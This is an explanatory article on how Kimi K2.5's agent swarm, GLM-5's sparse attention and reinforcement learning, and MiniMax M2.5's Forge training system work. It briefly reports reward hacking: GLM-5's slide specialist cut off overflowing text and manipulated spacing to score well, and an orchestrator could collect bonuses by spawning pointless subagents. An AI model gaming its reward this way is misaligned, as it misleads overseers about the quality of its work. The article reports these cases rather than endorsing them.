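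In one demonstration, Moonshot gave K2.5 a 24-hour recording, split into 32 videos, of someone playing the video game *Black Myth: Wukong* from start to finish. The orchestrator created one subagent for each video to note the main events and when the player reached a new level. It then read the 32 reports, created nine more subagents to cut short clips, and built a web page with a timeline.

Moonshot trained the orchestrator to decide how many subagents to create and what roles to give them, using a method called parallel-agent reinforcement learning (PARL). During this training, only the orchestrator's parameters change. The subagents run on fixed copies of the model saved at earlier points in its training. To save computation, Moonshot began with smaller models as subagents and moved to larger ones later.

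Moonshot froze the subagents because a swarm receives one score for its final answer, and that score does not show which agents did good work. The answer can be correct even if several subagents made mistakes, or wrong because one of twenty misread a page. Training every agent on that score would reward some bad work and penalise some good work. Each agent would also have to adapt to others that were changing at the same time, which makes training unstable. With frozen subagents, the orchestrator can treat their reports much like search engine results, and any improvement must come from better planning.

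The drawback is that the subagents never learn to work in a team. For example, they don't get better at interpreting the orchestrator's instructions or at judging which details to include in their reports.

### The reward and the failures it has to prevent

Moonshot calculates the orchestrator's reward for each attempt as a sum of three terms:

reward = λ₁ × parallel + λ₂ × finish + performance

The performance term measures how well the swarm completed the task. The parallel term rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, and the finish term rewards it for the share of assigned subtasks that the subagents complete. λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights on these last two terms.

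Without the parallel term, training can end in what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator does all the work itself. An untrained orchestrator divides tasks badly, so its early attempts to use subagents are likely to score worse than working alone. Training then discourages it from using subagents before it has learned to use them well. The parallel term counters this by giving the orchestrator a bonus for creating subagents, so it keeps trying them.

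The orchestrator can collect that bonus by starting dozens of subagents with pointless tasks, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The finish term makes this less rewarding, since subagents with vague or impossible tasks tend not to complete them, but it can't prevent it entirely. Ten subagents that all look up the same easy fact will all finish, and the orchestrator would get both bonuses for work that one subagent could have done.

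Moonshot therefore reduces both weights to zero over the course of training. As an invented example, suppose a single agent solves a task 90% of the time, a swarm solves it 80% of the time, a correct answer is worth 1, and the two bonuses together are worth 0.2. The swarm then earns an average of 1.0 and the single agent 0.9, so training favours the worse method. Once the bonuses are gone, the swarm earns only 0.8 and training favours the single agent. Moonshot has not published the weights it used or how quickly it reduced them.

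### Critical steps

When the bonuses disappear, something else has to make parallel work worthwhile. Moonshot uses a limit on time, which it measures in critical steps. It divides an attempt into stages. In each stage the orchestrator acts, usually in a single step, and may start a group of subagents. The stage lasts until the slowest of them has finished:

critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent)

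Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents, which need 10, 20 and 15 steps. The stage takes 1 + 20 = 21 critical steps, although the agents take 46 steps in total. If the orchestrator divides the same work into parts of 1, 1 and 43 steps, the total is still 46, but the stage takes 44 critical steps, almost as many as the 45 steps one agent would need to do all the work. An even division of 15 steps each would take only 16 critical steps.

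A limit on critical steps thus rewards an orchestrator for dividing work evenly, and creating more subagents helps only if it shortens the longest part. Moonshot combined the limit with training tasks that are hard for a single agent to finish in time, such as searching many independent sources, reading large sets of documents or downloading many files. The prompts contained no instructions to use subagents. Moonshot reports that both accuracy and the number of agents working at once rose steadily during training.

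However, critical steps do not measure the total amount of work. If the orchestrator in the first example added a fourth subagent that spent 20 steps checking facts the others had already found, the number of critical steps would remain 21, while the total number of steps would rise from 46 to 66.

### What the swarm achieved, and at what cost

Moonshot's main test of the swarm was WideSearch, a benchmark in which agents collect many facts from the web and enter them in a table. The score combines the share of required entries the agent finds with the share of its entries that are correct. K2.5 scored 72.8% as a single agent (72.7% in the detailed results) and 79.0% as a swarm. The swarm also took at most a third as long as the single agent to reach a given score, and sometimes less than a quarter as long.

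The often-quoted 4.5-fold speedup applies to the highest target score Moonshot plotted, 70%. At a target of 30%, the swarm was three times faster. Moonshot's technical report describes the speedup as a saving in execution time, but its launch post describes it as a reduction in critical steps that translates into time saved. The reductions in steps and time may differ in practice, because some steps take longer than others and a hundred agents need enough computing capacity to run at once.

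The gain in accuracy may partly reflect a weak baseline. In the single-agent test, Moonshot did nothing to free up space in the context window and counted a task as failed if the window overflowed. A swarm is less likely to run out of space because it has many windows. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, the single agent scored 60.6% without freeing up space and 74.9% when the scaffold deleted the history each time the window filled up. The swarm scored 78.4%, so simply deleting the history gave the single agent about four-fifths of the swarm's improvement.

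The successor model, K2.6, shows a similar pattern. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* reports that the model scored 83.2% on BrowseComp as a single agent that cleared its history and 86.3% as a swarm. On WideSearch, it scored 80.8% without a swarm, using a scaffold that removed old search results when the context window was full. That is higher than the K2.5 swarm's score, although K2.6 is also a better model in general. For accuracy alone, managing one agent's memory well seems to matter more than having many agents.

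Moonshot has not published how many tokens the swarm used in these tests. On WideSearch, it allowed the orchestrator and every subagent 100 steps each, so the swarm could do far more work than a single agent limited to 100 steps. Moonshot AI's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]*, a help page for subscribers, says that swarm tasks use "significantly more quota" than ordinary agent tasks. The extra usage may be worthwhile for a user in a hurry. But without token counts, nobody can compare the swarm with a single agent that uses as many tokens, for instance by attempting the task several times and choosing the best result.

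The speed also depends on how well a task divides. If 15 of a task's 45 steps each need the result of the one before, the task can run at most three times faster, however many subagents share the other 30. In another of Moonshot's demonstrations, finding the top creators in 100 YouTube categories, almost no step depends on another. Steps in fixing a software fault often do, because a programmer has to find the cause before writing the repair. WideSearch is close to the best case for parallel work. Moonshot's internal swarm benchmark, on which the score rose from 41.6% to 58.3%, consists of tasks chosen to suit it.

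*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), an outside test, gives less favourable results. It had ten models act as orchestrators on eight kinds of task. K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but using several agents saved it no more time than it saved Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with only a moderate number. K2.5 came second at finding the causes of software failures but scored only 12.1% on tasks taken from WideSearch, where three other open-weight models (DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.5) scored between 29% and 35%.

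This does not contradict Moonshot's own result, because the conditions were different. Gao and colleagues did not let the orchestrator use search tools itself and made it choose its subagents from six models made by other companies, whereas K2.5 had trained with versions of Moonshot's own models. The low score suggests that what K2.5 learned about dividing work does not carry over well to unfamiliar subagents. Early in training, K2.5 also earned a bonus for creating subagents, which may explain the high number of them, although the test can't establish that.

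*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a 2026 survey, describes K2.5 as the most openly documented commercial example of a trained orchestrator, but notes that outsiders can't reproduce the training from what Moonshot has published. Moonshot has not shown what happens when it removes one of the two bonuses or trains the subagents as well, so its reasons for these choices are plausible but have not been tested publicly.

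Moonshot extended the swarm to 300 subagents with K2.6 in April 2026. It released the 2.8-trillion-parameter K3 in July and K3.1 Pro in October. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more post-training.

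## GLM-5: sparse attention and reinforcement learning for long tasks

Moonshot's swarm handles a long task by dividing it among agents. Zhipu instead tried to make a single agent cheaper to run and easier to train on long tasks. Because an agent's record grows with every step, GLM-5 uses a form of attention that skips most of the earlier text. Zhipu also built a reinforcement learning system for attempts that vary widely in length.

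GLM-5 has roughly twice as many total parameters as Zhipu's GLM-4.5, which had 355 billion and was trained on 23 trillion tokens. Active parameters rose less, from 32 billion to 40 billion.

### The stages of training

| Stage | What Zhipu trained the model on |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | 27 trillion tokens, in sequences of about 4,000 |
| Context extension to 32,000 tokens | 1 trillion tokens |
| Context extension to 128,000 tokens | 500 billion tokens |
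| Context extension to 200,000 tokens | 50 billion tokens |
| Switch to sparse attention | About 23 billion tokens |
| Fine-tuning | Example answers and agent trajectories |
| Reasoning RL | Mathematics, science, code, and problems that require tools |
| Agent RL | Software, command-line and search tasks |
| General RL | Conversation, writing, translation and role-play |
| Distillation | Problems from the earlier stages |

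Zhipu's figure of 28.5 trillion tokens covers pre-training and the three extensions. For the extensions, Zhipu used books, papers, entire software projects and synthetic agent trajectories. It combined project files with reported faults and the changes that fixed them, which gave about 10 million fault-and-fix pairs and 160 billion tokens. According to Zhipu's technical report, *GLM-5*, the last extension improved the model even on inputs shorter than 128,000 tokens.

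Some of the trajectories used for fine-tuning contain mistakes. Zhipu left the mistakes in the text but excluded them from the training signal, so the model learned to recover from errors without learning to make them.

### How sparse attention works

In ordinary attention, the model compares each token with every earlier one. A text of 200,000 tokens contains about 20 billion such pairs, and every layer processes all of them. The number of pairs grows quadratically with length, so a text twice as long has about four times as many.

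DeepSeek developed a cheaper method, DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), and described it in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). It adds a small network, the lightning indexer, to each layer. For the current token *t*, the indexer gives every earlier token *s* a score:

score(t, s) = sum over heads j of wⱼ × max(0, qⱼ · kₛ)

The indexer converts the earlier token into a short list of numbers, kₛ. It converts the current token into several lists, one qⱼ for each of the indexer's parallel parts, or heads. The product qⱼ · kₛ is large when the two lists match well, and the formula counts negative products as zero. The weights wⱼ, which also depend on the current token, determine how much each head contributes. The model then selects the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores and applies ordinary attention only to those.

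For the last token of a 200,000-token text, 2,048 tokens are about 1% of the preceding tokens. Over the whole text, the main attention processes about 0.4 billion pairs instead of 20 billion. The indexer still has to score all 20 billion, but this takes relatively little compute because it has few heads and uses low-precision numbers. *IndexCache* (2026) describes it as needing an order of magnitude less compute than the main attention. If it needs exactly a tenth as much per pair, attention at 200,000 tokens takes about an eighth of the compute it would take without sparsity, and the indexer accounts for over four-fifths of that.

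Zhipu reports a smaller saving. It says DSA reduces attention computation by a factor of 1.5 to 2 on long sequences, so processing 128,000 tokens takes half as many processors. It does not explain how it arrived at these figures. Some of the difference may arise because counting pairs leaves out other work, such as fetching scattered entries from memory. On texts of fewer than 2,048 tokens, DSA saves nothing because the indexer selects every token.

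In GLM-5.2, Zhipu later reduced the indexer's own computation by having four consecutive sparse attention layers share one indexer. According to Zhipu's code repository, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, this cuts the computation per token by a factor of 2.9 in a context of a million tokens.

DSA does not save memory, because the indexer may select any earlier token, so all of them have to stay in memory. To save memory, GLM-5 uses another DeepSeek design, multi-head latent attention, which stores a compressed record of each token. The record takes 576 numbers per layer, compared with 2,048 in the more common design Zhipu tested it against. With 80 layers and two bytes per number, a 200,000-token context takes up about 18 gigabytes instead of 66.

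The compression initially reduced quality, lowering the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 38.5 to 33.5. Zhipu then changed the optimiser, the procedure that updates the parameters, so that it handled each attention head separately. This raised the score to 36.7, and the version with fewer, larger heads scored 36.6. Zhipu says the result matches the common design, although it is still about two points lower on this test.

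### Whether the selection loses information

Zhipu added sparse attention to GLM-5 late in training, after the last context extension. For the first 1,000 steps, the model kept using full attention while Zhipu trained only the indexer to predict which tokens full attention would weight most heavily. Zhipu then restricted attention to the tokens the indexer selected and trained the whole model for another 20 billion tokens. DeepSeek had used 943.7 billion tokens for the same stage, about 47 times as many.

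Zhipu calls the method "lossless by construction", arguing that the indexer can select any earlier token, however distant, so the model never permanently loses access to one. But at each layer, the current token can use only the 2,048 earlier tokens that the indexer ranks highest. If an important token ranks lower, the current token can't use it at that layer, although another layer may still select it.

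Zhipu's own comparison of the two versions of GLM-5, before fine-tuning and at 128,000 tokens, does not support the word "lossless" either.

| Test | Full attention | Sparse attention |
|---|---|---|
| Finding several hidden items (MQ-NIAH) | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Finding several values for one item (MV-NIAH) | 95.5 | 97.0 |
| Answering from a single passage (SQuAD) | 79.7 | 86.0 |
| Combining facts from several passages (HotpotQA) | 66.3 | 63.0 |

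The score on HotpotQA fell by 3.3 points. Combining facts may be harder for the indexer, because the second fact may not appear relevant until the first has been found. The score on SQuAD rose by 6.3 points, but leaving out tokens is unlikely to explain such a large gain. The sparse version also had 20 billion more tokens of training, and Zhipu reports no repeated runs, so extra training or chance could explain part of either change. The average over the four tests rose from 85.4 to 86.5. Zhipu also fine-tuned both versions on the same data and found no difference between them.

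An experiment on a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, gives clearer evidence of a loss. Zhipu tested it on RULER, a set of artificial tasks such as finding and tracking items in a long text. At 128,000 tokens, the model scored 79.21 with full attention but 71.35 with sparse attention after Zhipu had trained only the indexer. Training the whole model on another 150 billion tokens reduced the gap to 0.35 points. The selection therefore lost useful information at first, and the model and indexer had to adapt to it, so it is fair to describe the method as nearly lossless after training.

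Zhipu also tested two kinds of attention that need less computation on another model, GLM-9B. With sliding-window attention, each token could use only the 4,096 most recent tokens. Linear attention condenses everything earlier into a running summary of fixed size, so its computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. Zhipu replaced the attention in half of the model's layers and trained each version on 190 billion tokens. The table gives the scores at 128,000 tokens.

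| | RULER | Finding earlier turns in a conversation (MRCR) | Learning from examples in the prompt (HELMET-ICL) | Finding code (RepoQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 75.28 | 35.39 | 77.36 | 65.83 |
| Sliding window in alternate layers | 44.93 | 28.83 | 63.52 | 39.33 |
| Sliding window in layers chosen by a search | 69.59 | 33.58 | 74.60 | 51.17 |
| Linear attention (Gated DeltaNet) | 64.00 | 30.22 | 74.84 | 56.17 |
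| Simplified linear attention | 67.03 | 31.27 | 81.84 | 58.50 |

On RULER, the best of these versions lost 5.69 points, compared with 0.35 for DSA. The two results are not directly comparable because DSA ran on a different model with different training, and Zhipu reports only its RULER score. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that DSA is better at retrieving details. But simplified linear attention beat full attention by 4.48 points at learning from examples, so the alternatives to DSA do not always lose accuracy, although Zhipu suggests they do. These alternatives all started from a model trained with full attention, and linear attention might do better in a model that used it from the beginning.

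### Learning from groups of attempts

For reinforcement learning, Zhipu started from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from DeepSeek. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, 32 in GLM-5's reasoning stage, and the training program compares them with one another. Each attempt *i* receives a reward Rᵢ, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The program converts this into an advantage:

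Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 8 of the 32 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. A correct attempt counts for more on a problem the model rarely solves. If all 32 attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Zhipu therefore chose mathematics and science problems that GLM-4.7 rarely or never solved but that stronger models, including US ones, could solve.

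Training then adjusts the parameters to increase the following quantity, averaged over all tokens and attempts:

m × min(r × A, clip(r) × A)

Here r is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability before the update. A positive advantage makes the token more likely, and a negative one less likely. The clip keeps r between 0.8 and 1.28, so a single batch does little to change a token's probability any further.

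The factor m corrects for a mismatch between the program that generates the attempts as quickly as possible and the one that calculates the training updates. Both run the same model, but they round numbers differently and perform operations in a different order, so they can assign different probabilities to the same token. Zhipu divides the training program's probability by the generating program's. If the result is between 0.5 and 2, m equals that result. Otherwise m is zero and the token has no effect on training.

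Suppose the generating program gave a token a probability of 0.30. If the training program gives it 0.25, the ratio is 0.83 and Zhipu keeps the token. If the training program gives it 0.12, the ratio is 0.4 and Zhipu drops the token, because the update would otherwise rely on a choice that the training program is much less likely to make. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a coarser filter for the same problem, which drops whole attempts, and only those that scored below their group's average.

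Sparse attention made the mismatch worse because the indexer could select different tokens in the two programs, so the model would be working from different text in each. Fast methods of finding the 2,048 highest scores are often non-deterministic, so they can return slightly different selections for the same input. When Zhipu used such methods, performance collapsed after a few training steps, and the model's output became much less varied. Zhipu solved the problem by switching to a standard PyTorch function that is slightly slower but deterministic. It also froze the indexer's parameters during reinforcement learning.

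Zhipu could also have saved the indexer's selections during generation and reused them in training, as developers already do with the choice of experts in mixture-of-experts models. But at four bytes per position, storing 2,048 positions in each of 80 layers takes about 0.66 megabytes per token, or 66 gigabytes for a trajectory of 100,000 tokens. Zhipu rejected the approach as impractical.

### Keeping processors busy during long tasks

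An agent may finish one task in seconds and spend hours on another. An ordinary reinforcement learning system generates a batch of attempts, waits for the last one to finish, and only then updates the model. Suppose 32 attempts start together, each on its own processor. If 31 of them take five minutes and one takes two hours, the processors are busy only 7% of the time on average.

Zhipu put generation and training on separate processors. The generating processors produce trajectories continuously, and once they have completed a set number, the training processors use that batch to update the model. After every few updates, the training processors send the new parameters back. A central program manages more than 1,000 trajectories at once and balances the different kinds of task. Zhipu says this greatly improved efficiency but gives no measured speedup.

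The slowest attempts still take a long time, so Zhipu also sped them up by generating text with low-precision numbers and using small extra layers to predict several tokens ahead. The main model then checks the predicted tokens together, which is quicker than producing them one by one. On Zhipu's private prompts, GLM-5 accepted an average of 2.76 tokens per check, compared with 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

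Separating the two jobs makes the data stale. Training may update the model many times during a two-hour attempt, so the beginning and end of a trajectory can come from different versions, both older than the one being trained. To calculate r exactly, Zhipu would have to keep all these old versions. Instead, it records each token's probability when the token is generated, compares that with the current model's probability, and drops the token if the ratio is too far from 1. This check covers both outdated versions and the mismatch between programs, and Zhipu accepts that it introduces some bias.

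Zhipu also discards a trajectory if the oldest model version that contributed to it is too far behind the current one. The company has not published the limit. The rule probably removes the longest attempts most often, although the system was meant to handle long tasks.

Zhipu gives the training program the exact tokens the model generated. If the program received only the finished text and split it into tokens again, it might divide a word differently than the model did and attach rewards to the wrong tokens.

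### The tasks and their rewards

Zhipu built more than 10,000 environments from real software bugs in nine programming languages. Each includes tests that fail until the agent fixes the bug, and others that already pass and must continue to pass. Environments sometimes crash for reasons unrelated to the model, and Zhipu excludes the affected attempts. If more than half of a group of attempts remains, it fills the gaps with copies of some of the valid ones. Otherwise it discards the whole group.

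For search tasks, Zhipu generated questions from more than two million web pages. It removed any question that a model without tools answered correctly at least once in eight tries, or that an early agent could solve in a few steps.

Zhipu trained a specialist version of GLM-5 to make presentation slides and rewarded it for measurable features of the layout. The model learned to earn rewards without doing the work properly, by cutting off text that did not fit and manipulating the spacing. Zhipu changed the program that displays and measures the slides so that these tricks no longer worked. The share of slides with the correct proportions eventually rose from 40% to 92%, and human judges preferred GLM-5's slides to GLM-4.5's in 67.5% of comparisons.

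Although GLM-5 was trained for long tasks, Zhipu found that its accuracy in search tasks fell substantially beyond about 100,000 tokens of context. On BrowseComp, GLM-5 scored 55.3% with its full history and 62.0% when the scaffold kept only the five most recent tool results. It scored 75.9% when the scaffold also cleared the entire tool history each time the context exceeded 32,000 tokens, less than a sixth of the available window. Managing the agent's memory also made a large difference for Kimi K2.5.

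### Recovering lost skills

After the agent stage, Zhipu trained the model on general tasks such as writing and conversation. It combined three sources of reward because each has a weakness. Fixed rules cover only what developers can specify exactly, trained scoring models are easier to exploit, and language models acting as judges give less consistent scores. Zhipu also used answers written by people, because models that learn only from other models' answers tend to become wordy and formulaic.

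Each new stage can weaken skills from earlier ones. Zhipu's final step is therefore a form of self-distillation, in which saved versions of GLM-5 from the earlier stages act as teachers. The current model answers a problem from one of those stages, and the matching teacher calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token. The training program uses the difference as the advantage:

A = log(teacher's probability / current model's probability)

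If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the current model gives it 0.3, the advantage is about +0.7 and the token becomes more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.1 and the current model 0.4, the advantage is about −1.4. Each token gets its own signal instead of sharing one score for the whole attempt. Zhipu needs only one attempt per problem because it no longer compares attempts within a group. Zhipu says this step quickly restores lost skills, but its description gives no scores from before and after.

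### The anonymous test as Pony Alpha

Zhipu tested GLM-5 under the name Pony Alpha so that the company's name would not influence users' opinions. By Zhipu's preliminary count, about 45% of users correctly guessed that the model was GLM-5, while 25% guessed Claude Sonnet 5, 20% DeepSeek and 10% Grok. People already expected GLM-5 in February, so the blog post *Identifying Pony Alpha* (2026), written two days after Pony Alpha appeared, checked whether the model was GLM-5.

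The Pony Alpha test can't support Zhipu's conclusion that it silenced doubts about whether Chinese models could compete at the frontier. The model was free, which encouraged people to use it regardless of quality, and users chose for themselves whether to try it. Zhipu did learn how the model performed under heavy use on real tasks, and it may also have gained training data. Kilo, a coding tool that offered the model, warned users that the provider logged their prompts and the model's replies and might use them to improve the model. The five days before the official release left little time to use such data in GLM-5 itself, though Zhipu could have used it for later models.

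Zhipu repeated the experiment in August with another new GLM model, Ox Alpha. The Next Web's *The stealth model that beat DeepSeek belongs to Zhipu* reports that Ox Alpha became the most used model on OpenRouter, with more than twice DeepSeek's usage. The model had hidden instructions not to reveal its origin, but the research firm CTGT identified it before Zhipu's announcement, partly because it divided text into tokens exactly as the GLM-5 models do.

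GLM-5's successors were GLM-5.1 in April, GLM-5.2 in June, GLM-5.3 in August and GLM-5.4 in November, the last of which runs some of its layers several times for each token (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.4*).

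## MiniMax M2.5: reinforcement learning across many agent programs

MiniMax released M2.5 on 12 February, a day after GLM-5. The press had expected a smaller update, M2.2. The Decoder, citing the *South China Morning Post*, had reported that it would focus on parallel programming. M2.5 may be the same model renumbered, since MiniMax rewarded it during training for finishing tasks quickly, which favours working in parallel. MiniMax also trained it in many different scaffolds, including ones whose inner workings the training system could not observe.

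### A small model in a fast series

M2.5 has 229.9 billion total parameters, of which 9.8 billion are active, according to MiniMax's technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). Its active parameter count is about a quarter of GLM-5's. Each layer has 256 experts and uses eight of them for each token.

MiniMax released M2, the first model in the series, in late October 2025 after pre-training it on 29.2 trillion tokens. M2.1 and M2.5 followed within three and a half months. The machine-learning blog mlabonne (2026) points out that M2.5 has the same architecture as M2, so its gains come from further training. MiniMax engineer Olive Song said on a podcast that this training took about two months. The successors to M2.5 were M2.7 in March, M3, M3.1 Flash, and M4 in December. M4 has 2.74 trillion total parameters, about twelve times as many as M2.5.

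Unlike GLM-5, M2.5 uses full attention. An earlier MiniMax model, MiniMax-Text-01, mixed full and linear attention. The mixture seemed to match full attention on standard tests, but at a larger scale it was clearly worse at reasoning that connects several facts. For M2, MiniMax tested sliding-window attention in part of the model. This made no difference on two retrieval tasks at 32,000 tokens, but at 128,000 tokens the score for finding the most common words in a text fell from 90 to 72. After fine-tuning, the sliding-window version also solved fewer software faults (50.2% instead of 54.7%), although it did better on some shorter tasks. MiniMax concluded that no method requiring less computation was reliable enough yet, but it later adopted sparse attention in M3.

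For reinforcement learning, MiniMax collected pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) and used an agent to build a working copy of each project with its tests. It got more tasks from the same material by adding bugs, merging neighbouring changes, or reversing the problem. In a reversed task, the agent writes a test that must fail on the faulty code and pass on the repaired code. Tasks to build a new application have no existing tests, so MiniMax had another agent start the application, click through it and judge whether it worked.

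Zhipu had to restore skills that GLM-5 lost between training stages. To avoid this problem, MiniMax mixed reasoning, coding, agent and general tasks at every stage, and increased the share of agent and coding tasks later on. It has since switched to a different approach for M4, training separate specialist models in 28 fields and then merging them.

### How Forge trains a model inside other programs

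In many reinforcement learning systems, the training program runs the agent's loop itself. Engineers therefore have to rebuild each scaffold inside the training program, and rebuild it again when the scaffold changes. MiniMax's system, Forge, leaves the scaffold as it is. MiniMax's *Forge* (2026), a post from the day after the release, describes four main parts:

- The agent runs in its own scaffold and environment, where it calls tools and manages its own history.
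- A gateway receives the agent's requests and passes them to the model, much as a commercial API would.
- A data pool stores the resulting trajectories until the training program needs them.
- Two engines do the heavy computation. One generates the model's replies, and the other uses the stored trajectories to update the parameters.

Each request gives Forge one training example, made up of the text the model received and its reply. Forge treats everything else as part of the environment, including the tools, the scaffold's rules and any other agents. When the task ends, the training program uses the result to score all the replies that led to it, and it needs no information about why the scaffold sent a particular text.

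To add a new scaffold, engineers only have to direct its requests to the gateway. MiniMax says it connected hundreds of types of scaffold this way, with thousands of tool-calling formats. It also reports more than 100,000 "scaffolds and environments", most of which must be environments.

This variety matters because a model trained in only one scaffold can memorise that scaffold's conventions. One program might require an agent to rewrite a whole file, while another accepts only a list of changed lines. A model trained on hundreds of such formats has to read its instructions to know which one to use.

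The published evidence that M2.5 learned this general skill is weaker than it appears. In its launch post, MiniMax presents the model's results in Droid and OpenCode as a test of how well it handles unfamiliar programs. But MiniMax says in its Forge post that it used an OpenCode agent in training. M2.5 also scored lowest in OpenCode, about four points below its result in Claude Code. The low score may be due more to OpenCode than to M2.5, because Claude Opus 4.6 also did worse in OpenCode than in Droid. OpenForgeRL, an academic project with a similar aim, reports in its abstract on Hugging Face that some programs are much harder for models to learn than others.

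### Learning to work with a trimmed context

MiniMax found that a model begins to overlook important details well before its context window is full, a problem the company calls context rot. Trimming the history helps, as it did for Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5. But a model trained only on complete histories performs worse when its history suddenly changes.

MiniMax therefore included trimming in the training. The model can issue a command to trim the context, just as it can issue one to search the web, or the scaffold can trim the context by a fixed rule. In both cases the next training example begins with the shortened text. Training makes the kinds of summary that lead to successful attempts more likely. If the model summarises 40 pages of search results and leaves out a date it needs later, the attempt fails, and training makes that kind of summary less likely.

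MiniMax says this noticeably improved results in scaffolds that trim the context, but does not say by how much. Its BrowseComp test can't show the size of the improvement, because the scaffold deleted the entire history whenever it filled 30% of the window, so the model could not choose what to keep.

### The windowed queue

Like Zhipu, MiniMax had to keep slow attempts from leaving its processors idle. The simplest fix is to train on whichever attempts finish first, but this changes what the model learns from and when.

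Suppose ten tasks start together. Task 1 takes 20 minutes, task 6 takes 60, and the other eight take five minutes each. The table shows when the training program can collect each trajectory under three rules.

| | After 5 minutes | After 20 minutes | After 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict order | None | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 |
| First finished, first used | 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 1 | 6 |
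| Window of three | 2, 3 | 1, 4, 5, 7, 8 | 6, 9, 10 |

With a window of three, the training program can collect finished trajectories only from the first three places in the queue. After five minutes, the window holds tasks 1, 2 and 3, and the program collects 2 and 3, which have finished. Task 4 has finished too, but the window cannot move to include it until the program collects task 1, after 20 minutes. The window then moves to tasks 4, 5 and 6. The program collects 4 and 5, the window moves to 6, 7 and 8, and the program collects 7 and 8. Tasks 9 and 10 have to wait for task 6.

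Now suppose the program updates the model after every five trajectories. If it uses whatever finishes first, the first update contains only short tasks, and both long ones go into the second. In a real system with thousands of tasks, the model would train for a while on mostly easy work and then on mostly hard work. MiniMax says the updates then pull the model in different directions and make training unstable. With the window, each update contains one long task, as in strict order, but after 20 minutes the program has seven trajectories to work on instead of five.

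The window used here, 30% of the queue, is MiniMax's example. A larger window wastes less time but allows more departure from the original order. Some bias remains, since in a queue of 1,000 tasks, up to 299 could still overtake a slow one at the front. But the program eventually has to wait for the slow task, whereas Zhipu discards attempts that began too many model versions ago. MiniMax's rule is therefore less likely to remove the longest tasks from training, though it involves more waiting.

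### Merging shared text, and the 40-fold speedup

A scaffold resends the history at every step, so the training examples from one attempt overlap heavily. The tenth example contains almost everything in the ninth, so a program that processes each example separately repeats most of its calculations.

Forge merges examples that begin with the same text into a tree. It processes the shared beginning once and then each continuation separately. This does not change the result, because the model's calculation for a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Forge then separates the examples and scores each one as usual.

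*AREAL-DTA* (2026), which addresses the same problem, measures the possible saving by dividing the total number of tokens in the examples by the number that remain after merging. If every step adds the same amount of text and the scaffold deletes nothing, an attempt with *n* steps gives a ratio of

(1 + 2 + ... + n) / n = (n + 1) / 2

An attempt with 50 steps therefore has about 25 times as many tokens before merging as after. Reaching a ratio of 40 takes 79 steps, or 158,000 tokens at 2,000 tokens per step, which fits in M2.5's window of 192,000.

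MiniMax's claim of a 40-fold speedup in training is possible, but only for long attempts and compared with a program that merges no repeated text. When each step only adds to the history, a program can avoid most of the repetition without a tree by processing the complete record once. A tree helps more when the scaffold trims the context or several agents continue from the same point. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea at the video company Kuaishou and measured a speedup of up to 6.2 times in *Tree Training*. MiniMax also softened its claim from "approximately 40x" at the launch to "up to" 40 in the technical report three months later.

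The figure also leaves out the time the model takes to generate its attempts. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the company's report on an earlier reasoning model, says this is often the main bottleneck. If generation took 70 minutes and the training calculation 30, making the calculation 40 times faster would cut the total from 100 minutes to about 71, so the whole process would be only 1.4 times as fast.

### CISPO: keeping rare words in training

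MiniMax trained M2.5 on its own attempts using CISPO, a method the company introduced with M1. CISPO changes how GRPO, the method Zhipu started from, clips *r*, the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. In GRPO, a token from a good attempt has no further effect on that round of training once *r* passes the upper limit (1.28 for GLM-5).

This limit mainly affects rare tokens. A token with a probability of 80% can rise only to 100%, an *r* of 1.25, so it never reaches the limit. A token that rises from 1% to 2% has an *r* of 2 and drops out, although it is still unlikely. *MiniMax-M1* reports that the affected tokens included words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which a model produces when it starts to check its earlier reasoning. MiniMax updated the model 16 times on each batch of attempts, and these words often dropped out after the first update.

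CISPO limits the token's weight instead of dropping the token. For each token, training increases

min(r, 1 + ε) × A × log p

*p* is the token's probability under the updated model, and *A* is its advantage, which is positive if the attempt went well from that point on. The number ε sets the maximum weight. Training treats the weight, min(r, 1 + ε), as fixed and changes only *p*. With a maximum of 1.28, the token that rose from 1% to 2% would still influence the model, but with a weight of 1.28 instead of 2. The maximum prevents a few rare tokens from dominating an update, but *MiniMax-M1* acknowledges that it also introduces a slight bias.

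MiniMax tested CISPO by training an Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-32B, on mathematics. CISPO matched DAPO, a ByteDance method that raises GRPO's upper limit, in half as many training steps. The result is modest evidence for a method that MiniMax now uses mainly on agents, because it comes from AIME 2024, a math competition with only 30 problems. MiniMax kept using CISPO through M4, which is probably better evidence that it works, at least in MiniMax's own system.

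### Rewarding speed

To avoid relying on a single score at the end of a long attempt, MiniMax adds up three rewards at each step:

reward = α × process + β × speed + performance

The performance reward depends on how well the agent did the task. The process reward covers behaviour during the attempt, with penalties for mixing languages or writing a tool call in the wrong format. The speed reward is higher for attempts that take less time relative to a reference time. MiniMax has not published the weights α and β.

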